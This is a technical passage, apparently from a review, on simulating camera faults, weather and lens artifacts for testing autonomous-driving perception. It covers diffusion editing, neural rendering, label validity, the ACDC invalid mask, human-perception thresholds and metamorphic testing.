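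*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds four kinds of distortion to 16,000 dashcam frames from South Africa: radial lens distortion, random shifts that imitate hot air, smooth bending like that of uneven glass, and swirls. It also adds fog or flare to a separate set of 20,000 frames, using rough methods that don't use measured depth or the position of the sun.

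The team tested networks that restore the clean image, not detectors, so the results don't show how much a distorted view affects driving. The best network for fog and flare reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.5 decibels, but the networks for distortion left visible warps. The program saves a map of the shifts, which a tester could use to move the labels. It also generates new distortions for every frame. The distortion from a given windscreen and camera stays nearly constant, so a test drive should use one map throughout.

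Dirt on the glass is usually far out of focus. A speck 1 millimetre wide, 5 centimetres in front of a lens with a 3-millimetre opening, blocks at most a ninth of the light from any point in the scene. The camera records a soft patch about 80 pixels wide, up to 11 percent darker than its surroundings. The sharp black spots in many overlays are too dark and too small. Mud that covers the whole opening can hide part of the scene completely. Dirt also scatters sunlight, so the program should add stray light as well as darken the patch.

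Condensation covers the glass with tiny droplets that blur the picture and make it hazy. As with raindrops, photographing the same scene through a dry glass plate and a misted one may be easier than simulating the droplets.

### Faults in processing

A tester can simulate a demosaicing fault by processing raw data with the wrong colour order, which may swap red and blue. Skipping demosaicing leaves a pattern of single-colour pixels.

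High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras combine a long exposure for dark areas with a short one for bright areas. If a car moves across the image at 1,000 pixels per second and the exposures are 10 milliseconds apart, it shifts by 10 pixels between them, and a bad merge shows parts of both outlines. A single photograph shows the car in only one position, so the tester needs two raw exposures or a moving rendered scene to reproduce this defect.

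To simulate a tone-mapping defect, the program applies an unsuitable brightness curve to the linear data. A curve that is too dark can give a pedestrian and the road behind them the same stored value, and no later correction can separate them. The program compresses the image last. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and fog or noise added after compression would cover the block pattern instead of being compressed with the rest of the image. A photograph that is already compressed keeps its old blocks, and resizing it moves them off the new grid, so it is better to start from an uncompressed image.

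### What camera failures do to detectors and driving

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed the ways each part of a camera can fail and turned the list into 130 configurations, including 25 levels of blur, 36 pictures of dirt and 16 of scratched lenses. They applied these to KITTI street images and ran six car detectors on the results. Four detectors used one camera and two used a stereo pair, in which only one camera had the defect.

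The detectors' AP was between 86 and 90 percent on clean images. Dead pixels hardly affected it, and even with 500 of them the largest drop was from 88 to 84 percent. Most of the dirt and scratches were also harmless. Chromatic aberration was far worse, reducing the single-camera detectors' AP to between 23 and 56 percent at the milder of two levels and to between 1 and 14 percent at the stronger level with added blur. At the milder level, the stereo detector DSGN still reached 58 percent for boxes in the image, but its score for 3D positions dropped from 71 to 1 percent, so a tester who checked only the boxes would miss most of the failure.

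These experiments changed finished images, and the strengths of the defects were not based on measurements of failed cameras. Some results may also have technical causes. All four single-camera detectors fell below 10 percent when the colours were removed, although cars are easy to recognise in a grey photograph. One stereo detector stopped running on these images, so an unexpected file format may explain part of the loss. The images without demosaicing were twice as wide and high as the originals, and the single-camera detectors scored zero on them. That score reflects a software failure and is weak evidence of how well a detector copes with the missing colours.

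Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of the failures in the CARLA driving simulator, where a trained driving agent steered using one camera. They did 150 runs with each failure and 150 with clean images, which made 2,700 runs and about 80 simulated hours. The clean runs had 4 collisions, those with one dead pixel had 5, and those with banding had 6. Black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were the most harmful.

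Most collisions happened in turns, because the agent could often still detect a vehicle directly ahead but misjudged its own path. Some runs with a completely black image succeeded because the car drove straight and nothing was in its way. A run without a collision is therefore weak evidence that the system can see. The agent's training also included blur, noise and missing pixels, which may explain why dead pixels did little harm.

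The COCO-Degradation benchmark, from Becker and colleagues, includes 16 camera and system failures and 43 more conventional image changes, each at five severity levels. In tests on 5,000 photographs, the camera and system failures caused abrupt losses in the performance of the detector YOLOv10-m, unlike the usual effects of blur or noise. These failures need closely spaced levels, because testing only a mild and a severe version can miss the point at which the detector suddenly fails.

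### Checking the model against a camera

Engineers can measure most of the numbers in the sensor model with EMVA 1288, a standard from the European Machine Vision Association. They light the bare sensor evenly at many levels and plot the variance of the pixel values against their mean. Because the variance of shot noise, counted in electrons, equals the mean number of electrons, the slope is the gain K. If K is 0.4, for example, a mean of 1,000 electrons gives a mean pixel value of 400 and a variance of 0.4² × 1,000 = 160, and 160/400 = 0.4. The variance in darkness gives the read noise, dark exposures of different lengths give the dark current, and the level at which the sensor saturates gives the full-well capacity.

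Yoshimura and colleagues use a simpler version that needs only a series of raw photographs of a colour chart. They calculate the mean and variance of each pixel over time and repeat this at several gains.

Test charts show whether the complete simulation matches the camera. For *TaCOS* (2024), a simulator for designing robot cameras, researchers photographed a chart of grey bars, rebuilt it in the simulator, and found that the noise agreed well at each brightness. *Validation of image systems simulation technology using a Cornell Box* (2021) compares raw images from a Google Pixel 4a phone with simulated ones, using a colour chart in a small lit box. It requires blur, colour and noise to match in small regions, but doesn't require individual pixels to match, because noise is random. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found a close match for the sensor simulation they used.

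Such agreement is necessary, but a neural network may still respond differently to simulated and real images. EMVA 1288 covers only the sensor, so it leaves out later image processing, and a flat grey bar can't be used to check whether noise reduction erases a distant pedestrian. A network may also react to small patterns that don't show up in a comparison of averages. A new camera in a laboratory may behave differently from one that has spent years behind a hot windscreen.

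*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) tests a camera model with a traffic-cone detector. It compares the detector's performance on real and simulated images, and on different sets of real images. If the detector's score differs by 3 points between two real sets, a 3-point difference between real and simulated images is not evidence of a faulty camera model. *TaCOS* also compares performance on a vision task, using a moving test target and three robot cameras. These checks cover only the task and conditions tested, so a camera model that works for cones in daylight needs another check for pedestrians at night.

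## Editing hazards into real scenes with diffusion models and neural rendering

The formulas for fog, rain and flare leave most of a photograph unchanged, so a foggy street may keep its sharp shadows. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can repaint the whole scene, but they may also change what is in the street. Neural rendering rebuilds the street in 3D from a recorded drive so a program can place fog, water or snow at the right distances, though the reconstruction may get the street's shape wrong.

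### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A diffusion editor works on a compressed version of the photograph. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models*, built theirs on Stable Video Diffusion. Its encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which holds 192 colour values, into one cell of four numbers. These numbers are called latents. In one common method, the program then mixes the latents z₀ with random noise ε:

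z = αz₀ + σε,

where α sets how much of the original remains and σ sets the strength of the noise. A neural network trained to estimate clean latents from noisy ones removes the noise over a number of steps, often a few dozen. A text prompt such as "a rainy day" steers each step, so the network replaces what the noise has hidden with details that suit rain. Finally, a decoder turns the latents back into pixels.

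With little noise, the original shadows and dry asphalt remain and the rain looks weak. With more noise, the weather can change completely, but small objects are likely to disappear first. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 30 metres away covers about 15 latent cells, and the road might cover 6,500. If an object differs from its background by one unit in each of its n cells, it stands out from the noise by a factor of about α√n/σ. When α and σ are equal, the factor is 4 for the pedestrian and 81 for the road. When α is 0.3 and σ is 0.95, it is still 25 for the road but only 1.2 for the pedestrian, so the latents hold almost no trace of the person. Real latents are more complicated, but the calculation shows why editing a street scene can remove pedestrians even when the road is preserved.

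Other editing models, including the one by Lin and colleagues, start from pure noise and give the network the original photograph's latents as an extra input at every step. Some let the user set the influence of the photograph and the text separately. Too much weight on the text can distort the road, and too much on the photograph leaves the weather almost unchanged.

An edge map or depth map of the original image can also guide the network, which helps keep outlines in place. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits of this method. Settled snow and puddles change the shapes in a scene, so a map made in clear weather can be wrong for the new weather. Edge and depth maps also contain no colour information, so a car may keep its outline but change colour.

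### A lane-keeping test with edited frames

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested four lane-keeping models on edited frames from the Udacity driving simulator, not on edited photographs. The driving model saw the edited frame, while the simulator calculated how the car moved and whether it left the lane. Baresi and colleagues prefer this to generating the whole drive with a generative model, because such a model has no reliable physics and may show collisions that would not happen.

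The comparison covered three methods. Instruction editing changes the whole frame according to a text command. Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else. The third method refines the inpainted frame by mixing in 50 percent noise and then removing it, using an edge map as a guide. Higher noise levels risked losing the road.

A program then checked whether the road had kept its shape. It used a segmentation network to find the road before and after the edit, and rejected the image if the similarity score for the two areas was below 0.9.

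| Method | Images rejected | Failures found in the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

The rejection rates probably overstate the share of unusable images. In a survey, people agreed on whether the road had stayed the same in 87 pairs of images. The program rejected 36 of these pairs, but people considered the road unchanged in 16 of them. It accepted the other 51, but people thought the road had changed in three. The paper reports this as 3 percent of all pairs, but the share of accepted pairs, 6 percent, is more useful to a tester.

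The 600 failures are about 20 times as many as the simulator's own weather and times of day caused, but this comparison is weak evidence about real hazards. More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, whose images people rated as the least realistic. Another 69 occurred under edits labelled "sunny", "summer" or "afternoon", which are not normally hazardous conditions. The driving models were probably reacting partly to how the edited images looked. Each model also drove under nine edited conditions with each of three methods, and these extra runs gave it more chances to fail.

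A control edit would help separate these causes. The tester would pass the frame through the same editor but request the weather the frame already shows. If the system fails on that image too, the hazard is not the cause.

Inpainting leaves the road pixels untouched, so an edited night scene can have dark surroundings and a daylit road. The refinement step reduces such mismatches but can alter the road again. The simulator supplied a perfect outline of the road for inpainting, but a tester with a real photograph would have to draw one or rely on a segmentation network.

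In a second experiment, Baresi and colleagues edited three camera views in CARLA for InterFuser, a driving system that also uses lidar. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles on the edited images, compared with no infractions or collisions on the originals. The check on the edited images now covered pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights as well as the road, but it compared the areas these objects cover, so it could accept an image in which a red light had changed colour. Some of the 25 infractions may therefore result from editing errors.

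The team left out rain and snow because a slippery road may require different steering. Its results therefore cover changes in appearance and don't show how the systems would drive in a real storm.

Other work has relied on visual comparison. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) used NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer1 to turn simulated CARLA collisions into realistic videos with different weather. The example pictures appear to keep the scenes' layout, but they do not show that a driving system would respond to the videos as it would to real footage. In tests by Lim and colleagues, detectors still scored far lower on repainted renderings than on the matching photographs.

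### Keeping the weather steady from frame to frame

An image editor that treats each frame separately makes different random choices each time, so puddles and clouds may flicker. Baresi and colleagues dealt with this by training a small, fast network on 2,000 edited pairs for each condition and method. The network changes similar frames in similar ways, and it took only 12 milliseconds per frame, compared with 0.9 to 2.2 seconds for the diffusion models.

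WeatherWeaver, a system by Lin and colleagues, edits several video frames together. It uses one model to remove weather and another to add it. The user sets separate strengths for cloud, fog, rain, falling snow, puddles and settled snow. Raindrops and snowflakes often failed to appear when the team removed the parts of the network that connect frames.

Training such a system requires pairs of images showing the same scene with and without weather, which are hard to film. Lin and colleagues combined 2.08 million pairs rendered in Unreal Engine, 1.15 million made by an image generator, and 460,000 made by using their own model to remove real weather from online videos.

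WeatherWeaver's image generator often ignored its prompts, so the team kept the 4 percent of its still-image samples that best matched their captions and used them for training, according to the original paper. Tijink and colleagues, who developed the CascadeRS rain program, say that WeatherWeaver kept only the top 4 percent of its outputs, but the figure is not the share of its finished videos that were usable.

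In a survey, people preferred WeatherWeaver's weather to that of four other editors in 59 to 89 percent of comparisons. The measurements also show a trade-off between adding strong weather and leaving the scene unchanged. The editor TokenFlow preserved the structure of the scenes best but scored lowest for showing the requested weather. WeatherWeaver scored highest for weather and second highest for structure.

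Lin and colleagues did not test whether a detector fails in the added weather as it would in real weather. They warn that their model does not always preserve faces and text, and that it struggles with night scenes. They attribute much of the lost detail to the encoder's compression. The pedestrian 60 metres away in the earlier example is about one cell wide, so encoding and decoding alone may damage the pedestrian's image. A tester can check this by encoding and decoding the clear video without editing it, then running the detector on the result.

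### Rewarding an editor for keeping the scene

RealWeather, the editor by Ning and colleagues, learns from real bad-weather videos. The team generates an approximate clear-weather version of each video, then trains the model to turn that version back into the original. The clear versions lack effects such as sun glare and motion blur, so the team gradually replaces them with better ones that the model produces. According to Ning and colleagues, the results include tyre splashes and moving wipers, which few rain programs simulate.

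A second stage of training discourages the model from adding or removing objects. A segmentation network outlines lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and the output, and the model receives a higher reward when the outlines overlap more.

In fog or heavy rain, however, the segmentation network might miss a pedestrian who is still there, wrongly lowering the reward. Ning and colleagues therefore calculate the reward without a weather prompt, because the model then tends to leave the weather unchanged. The model learns to preserve pedestrians in unchanged weather, and the team relies on it doing the same in rain and snow. They report better preservation than earlier methods, but a tester should still check the pedestrians in the finished bad-weather video.

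### World models as weather generators

A driving world model generates video of a drive and can respond to controls such as steering. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, uses the world model *GAIA-2* (2025) to vary real recordings. The model adds some noise to a video, then removes the noise with a different weather condition or time of day specified. The trade-off between producing strong weather effects and preserving small objects therefore probably applies to this method too.

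NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) generates driving video from a text prompt combined with either a video rendered from a detailed road map or lidar data. The map or lidar data fixes the layout, so the labels for lanes and vehicles still fit. The prompt can specify heavy rain, a snowstorm or a street on fire.

For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA used an AI model to judge whether each video showed the requested weather, time of day and road surface. At least one of the two sizes of Cosmos 3 matched or beat the previous model on every driving measure. This method can check whether a road looks wet, but not whether the rain falls at 20 millimetres per hour.

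NVIDIA's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (November 2026) describes a system that generates several camera views and lidar data together as new controls arrive. Another version changes the appearance of a single camera view while an ordinary simulator tracks the objects. This partly answers Baresi and colleagues' objection, because the generative model no longer controls where the cars are, although it can still draw them incorrectly.

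NVIDIA says that using the system to test a driving policy requires "separate closed-loop validation". In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it sees next, so a small error in the picture can change the rest of the drive. The encoder also combines four frames into one step, which covers 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second. This compression might remove very short hazards, such as a traffic light that looks dark for a single frame because of LED flicker.

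### Rebuilding a street from a recording

Neural rendering starts with many pictures of the same place taken from known camera positions. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density and a colour. Density is zero in clear air and high at a wall. To compute a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours, giving less weight to points behind dense material. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match those in the original pictures.

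3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The program projects them onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them:

C = Σ cᵢαᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Here cᵢ is the colour of an ellipsoid and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. The remaining factors are the shares of light that the nearer ellipsoids let through. If a fog ellipsoid with a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.3 lies in front of a solid car with a brightness of 0.1, the pixel's value is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

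Once the program has a 3D model of the street, it can add a hazard and render the scene from any viewpoint, although errors usually grow with distance from the recorded route. Because every view comes from the same model, the buildings do not change from frame to frame, as they can with an image editor.

*ClimateNeRF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to combine a radiance field with simulated weather. It makes smog by adding a constant density to the whole scene. In empty air this gives exactly the scattering formula for uniform fog, with the added density as the attenuation coefficient β. A density of 0.03 per metre therefore means a visibility of 100 metres, if the reconstruction uses metres. A reconstruction from ordinary photographs alone has no fixed scale, but lidar or the known distance between two cameras can supply one.

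Li and colleagues simulate a flood by inserting a rippled water surface. When a line of sight hits the water, the program follows the reflected ray back into the radiance field to find what the water should reflect. To simulate snow, the program places soft white balls on upward-facing surfaces. The user can therefore set the water level or snow thickness directly.

Realism ratings are a poor guide to validity, as a comparison of ClimateNeRF with the image generator Stable Diffusion shows. Stable Diffusion produced realistic floods but added cars and trees. People nevertheless preferred its floods to ClimateNeRF's in still pictures, though they preferred ClimateNeRF's in videos, where changes between frames were visible.

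Adding fog can reveal geometry errors that are invisible in clear weather. A standard radiance field can reproduce the original photographs even if it contains faint blobs in empty air or places the sky at the wrong distance. A sky at the wrong distance becomes patchy in fog. Li and colleagues reduced these errors with additional training rules for the sky and for surface directions.

### Simulating rain on the reconstructed road

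Dai, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *RainyGS*, simulate water on a street made of Gaussians. They render the scene from above to obtain a height map of the ground, then let drops fall on it. Each drop with radius r raises the water in its map cell by

4πr³ / (3Δx²),

where Δx is the width of the cell. A drop 2 mm wide raises the water in a cell 1 cm wide by 0.04 mm. Equations for shallow water then move the water across the map and produce ripples. A second height map marks roofs and other cover, so that drops landing there do not wet the ground below.

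The program computes reflections from the distances and surface directions in the scene, so the reflection of a car ahead can begin where its tyres touch the road. CascadeRS's mirrored picture does not guarantee this. A frame takes 0.032 seconds, compared with 1.94 seconds when the program traces rays through the whole scene.

The method is fast because it uses screen-space reflections, which cannot show objects outside the picture. It also needs a smooth reconstruction of the road. If the road was recorded from too few angles, the reconstruction may have bumps and hollows that make water collect in the wrong places. Dai and colleagues note that adding more water can cover the uneven ground. This may improve the picture, but it also makes the hazard stronger, so light rain may be the hardest case to reproduce.

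Users choose between settings such as drizzle and downpour. Since the simulation tracks the size and number of drops, a tester could convert these settings to millimetres per hour by adding up the volume of water that falls on the map.

### Combining an editor with simulated particles

Wet air and an overcast sky change the whole image, not just the road. *WeatherEdit* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a diffusion-based editor for the background and simulated particles for fog and falling rain or snow. It edits the recorded images first, builds a Gaussian scene from the results, and adds the particles as further Gaussians.

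In their comparison, another editor, TurboEdit, turned pedestrians in one foggy scene into reflections in the water and trees. If the image kept its original labels, a detector that correctly found no pedestrians there would be scored as having missed them.

To reduce flicker, WeatherEdit's editor compares each frame with those before and after it, and each side camera with the front one. This lowered the error between successive frames only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.041, and the colour difference between cameras from 0.272 to 0.245. The 3D reconstruction may average the remaining differences into blur.

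The user sets the severity by changing the number, shape and speed of the particles, up to a level called "heavy". To save computing time, the particles fill only a box that travels with the camera. They fall and drift inside it, but the car's speed does not move them towards the windscreen. Unless the tester adds that speed to the particles' motion (about 14 metres per second at 50 km/h), the snow will look as it does from a parked car.

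### How much filtering can achieve

*A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* shows how many edited scenes a strict filter can remove. The project used InstructPix2Pix, which Baresi and colleagues also used, to create rain and snow, then drew streaks or flakes on top. Other programs added fog, turned day into night or extended the picture's edges to make objects look smaller.

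To measure how well an edit preserved the scene, the team compared features extracted by DINOv3, a general image-recognition network. It kept a scene only if eight of its edited versions all reached a similarity of 0.85. This limit kept 3,109 scenes, whereas 0.70 would have kept 9,827 and 0.90 only 688. Because the count varies so much with the limit, knowing that a scene passed the filter is of little use without knowing the limit.

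The filter compares whole images, so it can accept a picture in which a worker who appears small in the frame has disappeared. It may also favour scenes that are easy to edit, such as those with large machines, over the crowded scenes where mistakes are most likely. The team exempted heavy rain, rain at night and snow at night from the filter.

These three conditions were also among the least convincing. The FID between the original construction photographs and ACDC's real rain was 199. Light artificial rain reduced it to 192, but heavy rain raised it to 238 and rain at night to 204. All four scores partly reflect the difference between building sites and streets. For rain at night, the program had to change the weather, turn day into night and then draw the rain, so errors could build up. The dataset includes no detector results, so its effect on a vision system is unknown.

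### Severity, typical weather and the sun

WeatherWeaver's strengths for fog and rain run from 0 to 1. In the rendered training images, they correspond to quantities in Unreal Engine, such as fog density or the number of drops. For the online videos, an AI model estimated them from the pictures. The strengths are therefore useful for ordering images from mild to severe, but a strength of 0.5 does not specify a visibility in metres.

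An editor tends to produce weather like that in its training pictures, so it may handle unusual conditions poorly. WeatherEdit's editor was trained on 1,237 image pairs from three driving datasets, and WeatherWeaver's online videos show dramatic storms and snowfall. Filtering generated images by how well they match a caption probably also favours obvious weather. If few training pictures show a visibility of 30 metres, a prompt for "extremely dense fog" may give only a darker version of ordinary fog.

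WeatherEdit's training images also include some from ACDC. An editor trained on ACDC may produce images that match the dataset well because it has learned the look of ACDC's camera and streets, so a close match would be weak evidence that the weather is realistic.

For fog, a tester can avoid both problems by using the editor only to soften shadows and dull the sky, then adding fog of a known density with the scattering formula. The formula's own limits remain, including uniform fog and sharp outlines.

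Ordinary images, whether photographs or the output of an editing model, cannot store the sun's real brightness, so flare and reflections calculated from them are far too weak. Scenes reconstructed from such images have the same limit. RainyGS works around this by adding a separate highlight in the sun's direction, but the highlight's shape comes from a standard graphics formula and its brightness is not measured.

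Blending fog into a reconstruction using ordinary pixel values also makes it too thin or too thick, as it does in a photograph, because those values aren't proportional to light. Mildenhall and colleagues trained a radiance field on raw images, which keeps the values proportional. Using several exposures extends the range of brightness further, but few driving recordings contain them.

Before adding a hazard to a reconstruction, a tester should render the clear scene from the original camera positions and run the system on both the rendered and the recorded frames. The tester should compare the results object by object, because the system can get the same average score on both sets while missing different pedestrians. If a person is already missing from the clear reconstruction, the system's failure to detect that person after fog is added can't be attributed to the fog.

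## Valid images and correct labels

An artificial test image can go wrong in three unrelated ways. It may show something that could never happen, such as a white disc of glare in front of a tree. It may look plausible but lack the intended hazard, as when a program that should add rain only gives the street a bluish tint. Or the editing model may add convincing fog but also remove a van, which makes the van's label wrong. Testers therefore have to check for each problem separately. A high realism score is some evidence that the scene is possible and shows the intended hazard, but almost no evidence that the label is still correct.

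### A pedestrian lost in the fog

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 150 metres away keeps about 1 percent of their contrast, according to the scattering formula. If the person's coat has a linear-light value of 0.1 and the fog 0.8, the coat and the fog differ by about one level out of 255 in the finished image. No one can reasonably expect a camera-based detector to find this person. But if the foggy image keeps the clear photograph's labels, a detector that reports nothing there is marked wrong for missing a pedestrian.

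This is an example of the oracle problem, the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a generated test input. Deleting the label doesn't solve it, because a correct detection of the pedestrian would then count as a false alarm. Contrast also fades gradually, so any cutoff distance for deleting labels would be arbitrary.

The choice of labels can greatly change a result. Suppose a foggy test set contains 100 labelled pedestrians, 30 of whom are invisible, and a detector finds 63 of the other 70. Its recall is 63 percent if all the inherited labels count and 90 percent if only visible pedestrians count.

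### Labels from the renderer or the clear photograph

A renderer's labels describe exactly what is in the scene, but not what the camera can see. A rendered pedestrian at 150 metres therefore causes the same problem as a photographed one, unless the tester also measures how visible the pedestrian is. To do this, the tester can render the scene with and without the pedestrian, as with reflections. The difference between the two images is the signal available to a detector. The tester can compare this signal with the sensor noise and store the result next to the label.

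For fog added to a photograph, the transmission at each pixel serves a similar purpose. A tester might mark every person whose contrast is below 5 percent as hidden. But 5 percent is only the conventional threshold for defining visibility, and a large lorry may be recognisable at a lower contrast than a distant child.

Labels reused from the original photograph need no new annotation, and they remain correct as long as the program leaves every object in place. They become wrong when a lens simulation shifts the picture or a generative model repaints it. In the second case, someone has to inspect the images to find out which labels are wrong.

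According to EMC2's VITRO poster, hand-made labels take a lot of effort, are prone to error and can differ from one person to another.

### Leaving areas out and accepting blank answers

One remedy is to exclude doubtful areas from the score. The VITRO poster includes an old example from edge detection, in which a person marks where the program should find an edge, where it should find none, and where the result doesn't matter ("don't care"). The street dataset Cityscapes also leaves pixels without a usable class out of the score.

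Excluding the pedestrian at 150 metres from the score avoids unfairly penalising a detector that misses them. But the detector also gets no credit for finding them and no penalty for falsely detecting a second pedestrian beside them. If fog hides the whole scene, the image is left out of the score altogether, even though a driving system should detect when dense fog blocks its view.

WildDash deals with this through negative test cases, which are images that the system is not expected to handle. Its original benchmark had 141 ordinary images and 15 negative ones, including abstract pictures and a street scene turned upside down. A system is scored as correct if it marks its output for a negative image as invalid. For the upside-down street, the correct class is also accepted because the road and sky are still recognisable. In the WildDash team's tests, a network's confidence was much lower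 on altered and irrelevant images, which suggests that a system could withhold its answer when its confidence is low.

Negative cases, such as a white-out, are only useful alongside ordinary ones, because a system that always reports that nothing is visible would pass every negative case. With 15 images, each image also accounts for almost 7 percentage points of the score.

### Marking what the weather hides

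Many images are partly clear and partly unreadable. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) describes a labelling process for its dataset that separates the clear parts from the unreadable ones. An annotator first labels the bad-weather image alone and leaves blank any pixel whose class is in doubt. The annotator then looks at the clear-weather image of the same place and at the surrounding video, fills in the gaps and corrects mistakes. Pixels whose label changed between the two stages form the "invalid" mask. Pixels still unclear after the second stage stay unlabelled and don't count. The process took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

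The mask makes it possible to reward a network for knowing where it can't see. The network has to give a confidence for every pixel as well as a class. At a chosen confidence threshold, the score for a class is

(TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI),

where TP, FP and FN are the correct, false and missed pixels among those above the threshold. TI is the number of pixels below the threshold that are in the invalid mask, and FI the number below it that are not. Averaging over many thresholds and all classes gives the average uncertainty-aware IoU.

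Suppose a pedestrian covers 200 pixels and fog hides 120 of them. A network labels the 80 visible pixels correctly and the 120 hidden ones as building. The ordinary score for the pedestrian is 80/200, or 0.4. If the network's confidence in the 120 wrong pixels is below the threshold, the score rises to (80 + 120)/200, or 1.

Sakaridis and colleagues trained the network DeepLabv3+ on ACDC and scored it with three kinds of confidence (in percent):

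| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| The network's own | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Perfect (taken from the mask) | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Using the network's own confidence gave worse results than using no information. The confidence was evidently low in many places where the image was clear, or high where it was not. The gap between the first and last rows is largest at night, so information about which areas are not visible would improve the network's results most then.

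This method suits artificial fog and rain well because each artificial image, unlike those in ACDC, has an exact clear original, which is usually already labelled. The tester only needs someone to label the hazardous version without seeing the original. Differences between the two sets of labels then show what the hazard has hidden, although some will be ordinary labelling mistakes.

### When a hidden object still matters

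There is a good argument against excusing a system for missing something just because people can't see it either. A safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough, has to cover pedestrians whether or not anyone can see them. A car at 50 km/h can stop within about 28 metres, so missing someone 150 metres away does no harm. With the same reaction time and braking, a car at 130 km/h needs about 129 metres, so it has to detect the person almost immediately, using another sensor if necessary, or slow down because of the fog.

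*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much camera-only labels can miss. The dataset has 2,500 driving images, with matching data from a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. Annotators labelled each image by itself, then again using the lidar and event data, neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording. The second stage raised the share of labelled pixels by about 10 percentage points to 78.5 percent and the number of individually labelled objects by about half.

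A camera-only network achieved a panoptic quality of 58.0 percent on the first set of labels and 46.9 percent on the second. Panoptic quality measures both the classification of each pixel and the separation of individual objects. The 11-point difference comes entirely from the labels. Adding the other three sensors to the network's input raised the second score from 46.9 to 53.6 percent overall and from 39.4 to 49.7 percent at night. Other sensors can therefore detect some, but not all, of what a camera misses. In fog, 22 percent of the labelled objects returned no lidar signal.

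A tester should keep both kinds of label. Labels for what is visible are fair for judging a camera-based detector, but judging the car requires labels for what is present, because they show how often the car would have to rely on another sensor or a lower speed.

### People as the standard

To decide what counts as visible, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, collected judgements from about 2,000 online participants. They used the CV-HAZOP list to choose image changes that correspond to real hazards, and tested eight, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and noise. Participants saw a picture for 0.2 seconds, then a noise pattern, and answered whether the picture contained a car. Five people judged each picture.

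To compare different kinds of change, Hu and colleagues used visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives. The amount of change is 1 − VIF, or zero if people can't notice the change or it improves the picture. They then found the point where people's answers became significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, that point was a change of 0.84. Under their requirement, a vision system's accuracy must not drop before that point either.

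A second threshold marks where people's answers stop being consistent. When contrast was altered, their accuracy held until the alteration reached 0.77, but they began to change their answers at 0.28. Testing a system against this second threshold requires no labels, because the test only compares the system's answers before and after the image is altered.

None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but some came close. Under noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.5 to 99.1 percent. Hu and colleagues treat human performance as a minimum, so some systems may still need to do better to be safe.

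A tester can't use these thresholds to decide the case of the pedestrian in fog, because the experiment included neither fog nor rain. It also measured the change to the whole picture, whereas the same fog can hide a distant person and leave a nearby car clear. The thresholds also depend on the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. A tester would have to repeat the experiment with foggy streets and pedestrians at known distances.

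A larger follow-up by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, had 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 object categories, but again no fog or rain. It compares accuracy over the whole range from an intact picture to a completely destroyed one, using the index

1 − (people's average lead over the network) / (people's average accuracy).

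People's lead counts as zero wherever the network is better. If people average 80 percent and lead by an average of 20 points, the index is 0.75. No network matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, though a few were slightly better at certain levels. Different kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, but their effects on networks varied. Testers could therefore measure people on one kind of noise and reuse the result for the others, but they would still have to test the network on every kind.

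### Tests that only require consistency

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs have an expected relationship, so it does not need a correct answer. For example, a car should steer in nearly the same direction when the same road becomes slightly foggy. DeepTest, a program from 2018, tested steering networks this way by adding blur, fog and rain to images and changing their brightness. It tolerated a change in steering angle if the square of the change was at most a set multiple of the network's mean squared error on the original images. DeepRoad, from the same year, used a generative network to add snow and heavy rain.

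These tests take little work and need no new labels, so they are a good way to search large image collections for problems. But they don't catch a network that misses a pedestrian in both images, because its results are consistent. Consistency is also the wrong requirement in dense fog, where the car should slow down and a camera can't be expected to find everyone. A better rule would be that thicker fog must not increase the distance at which the system detects pedestrians.

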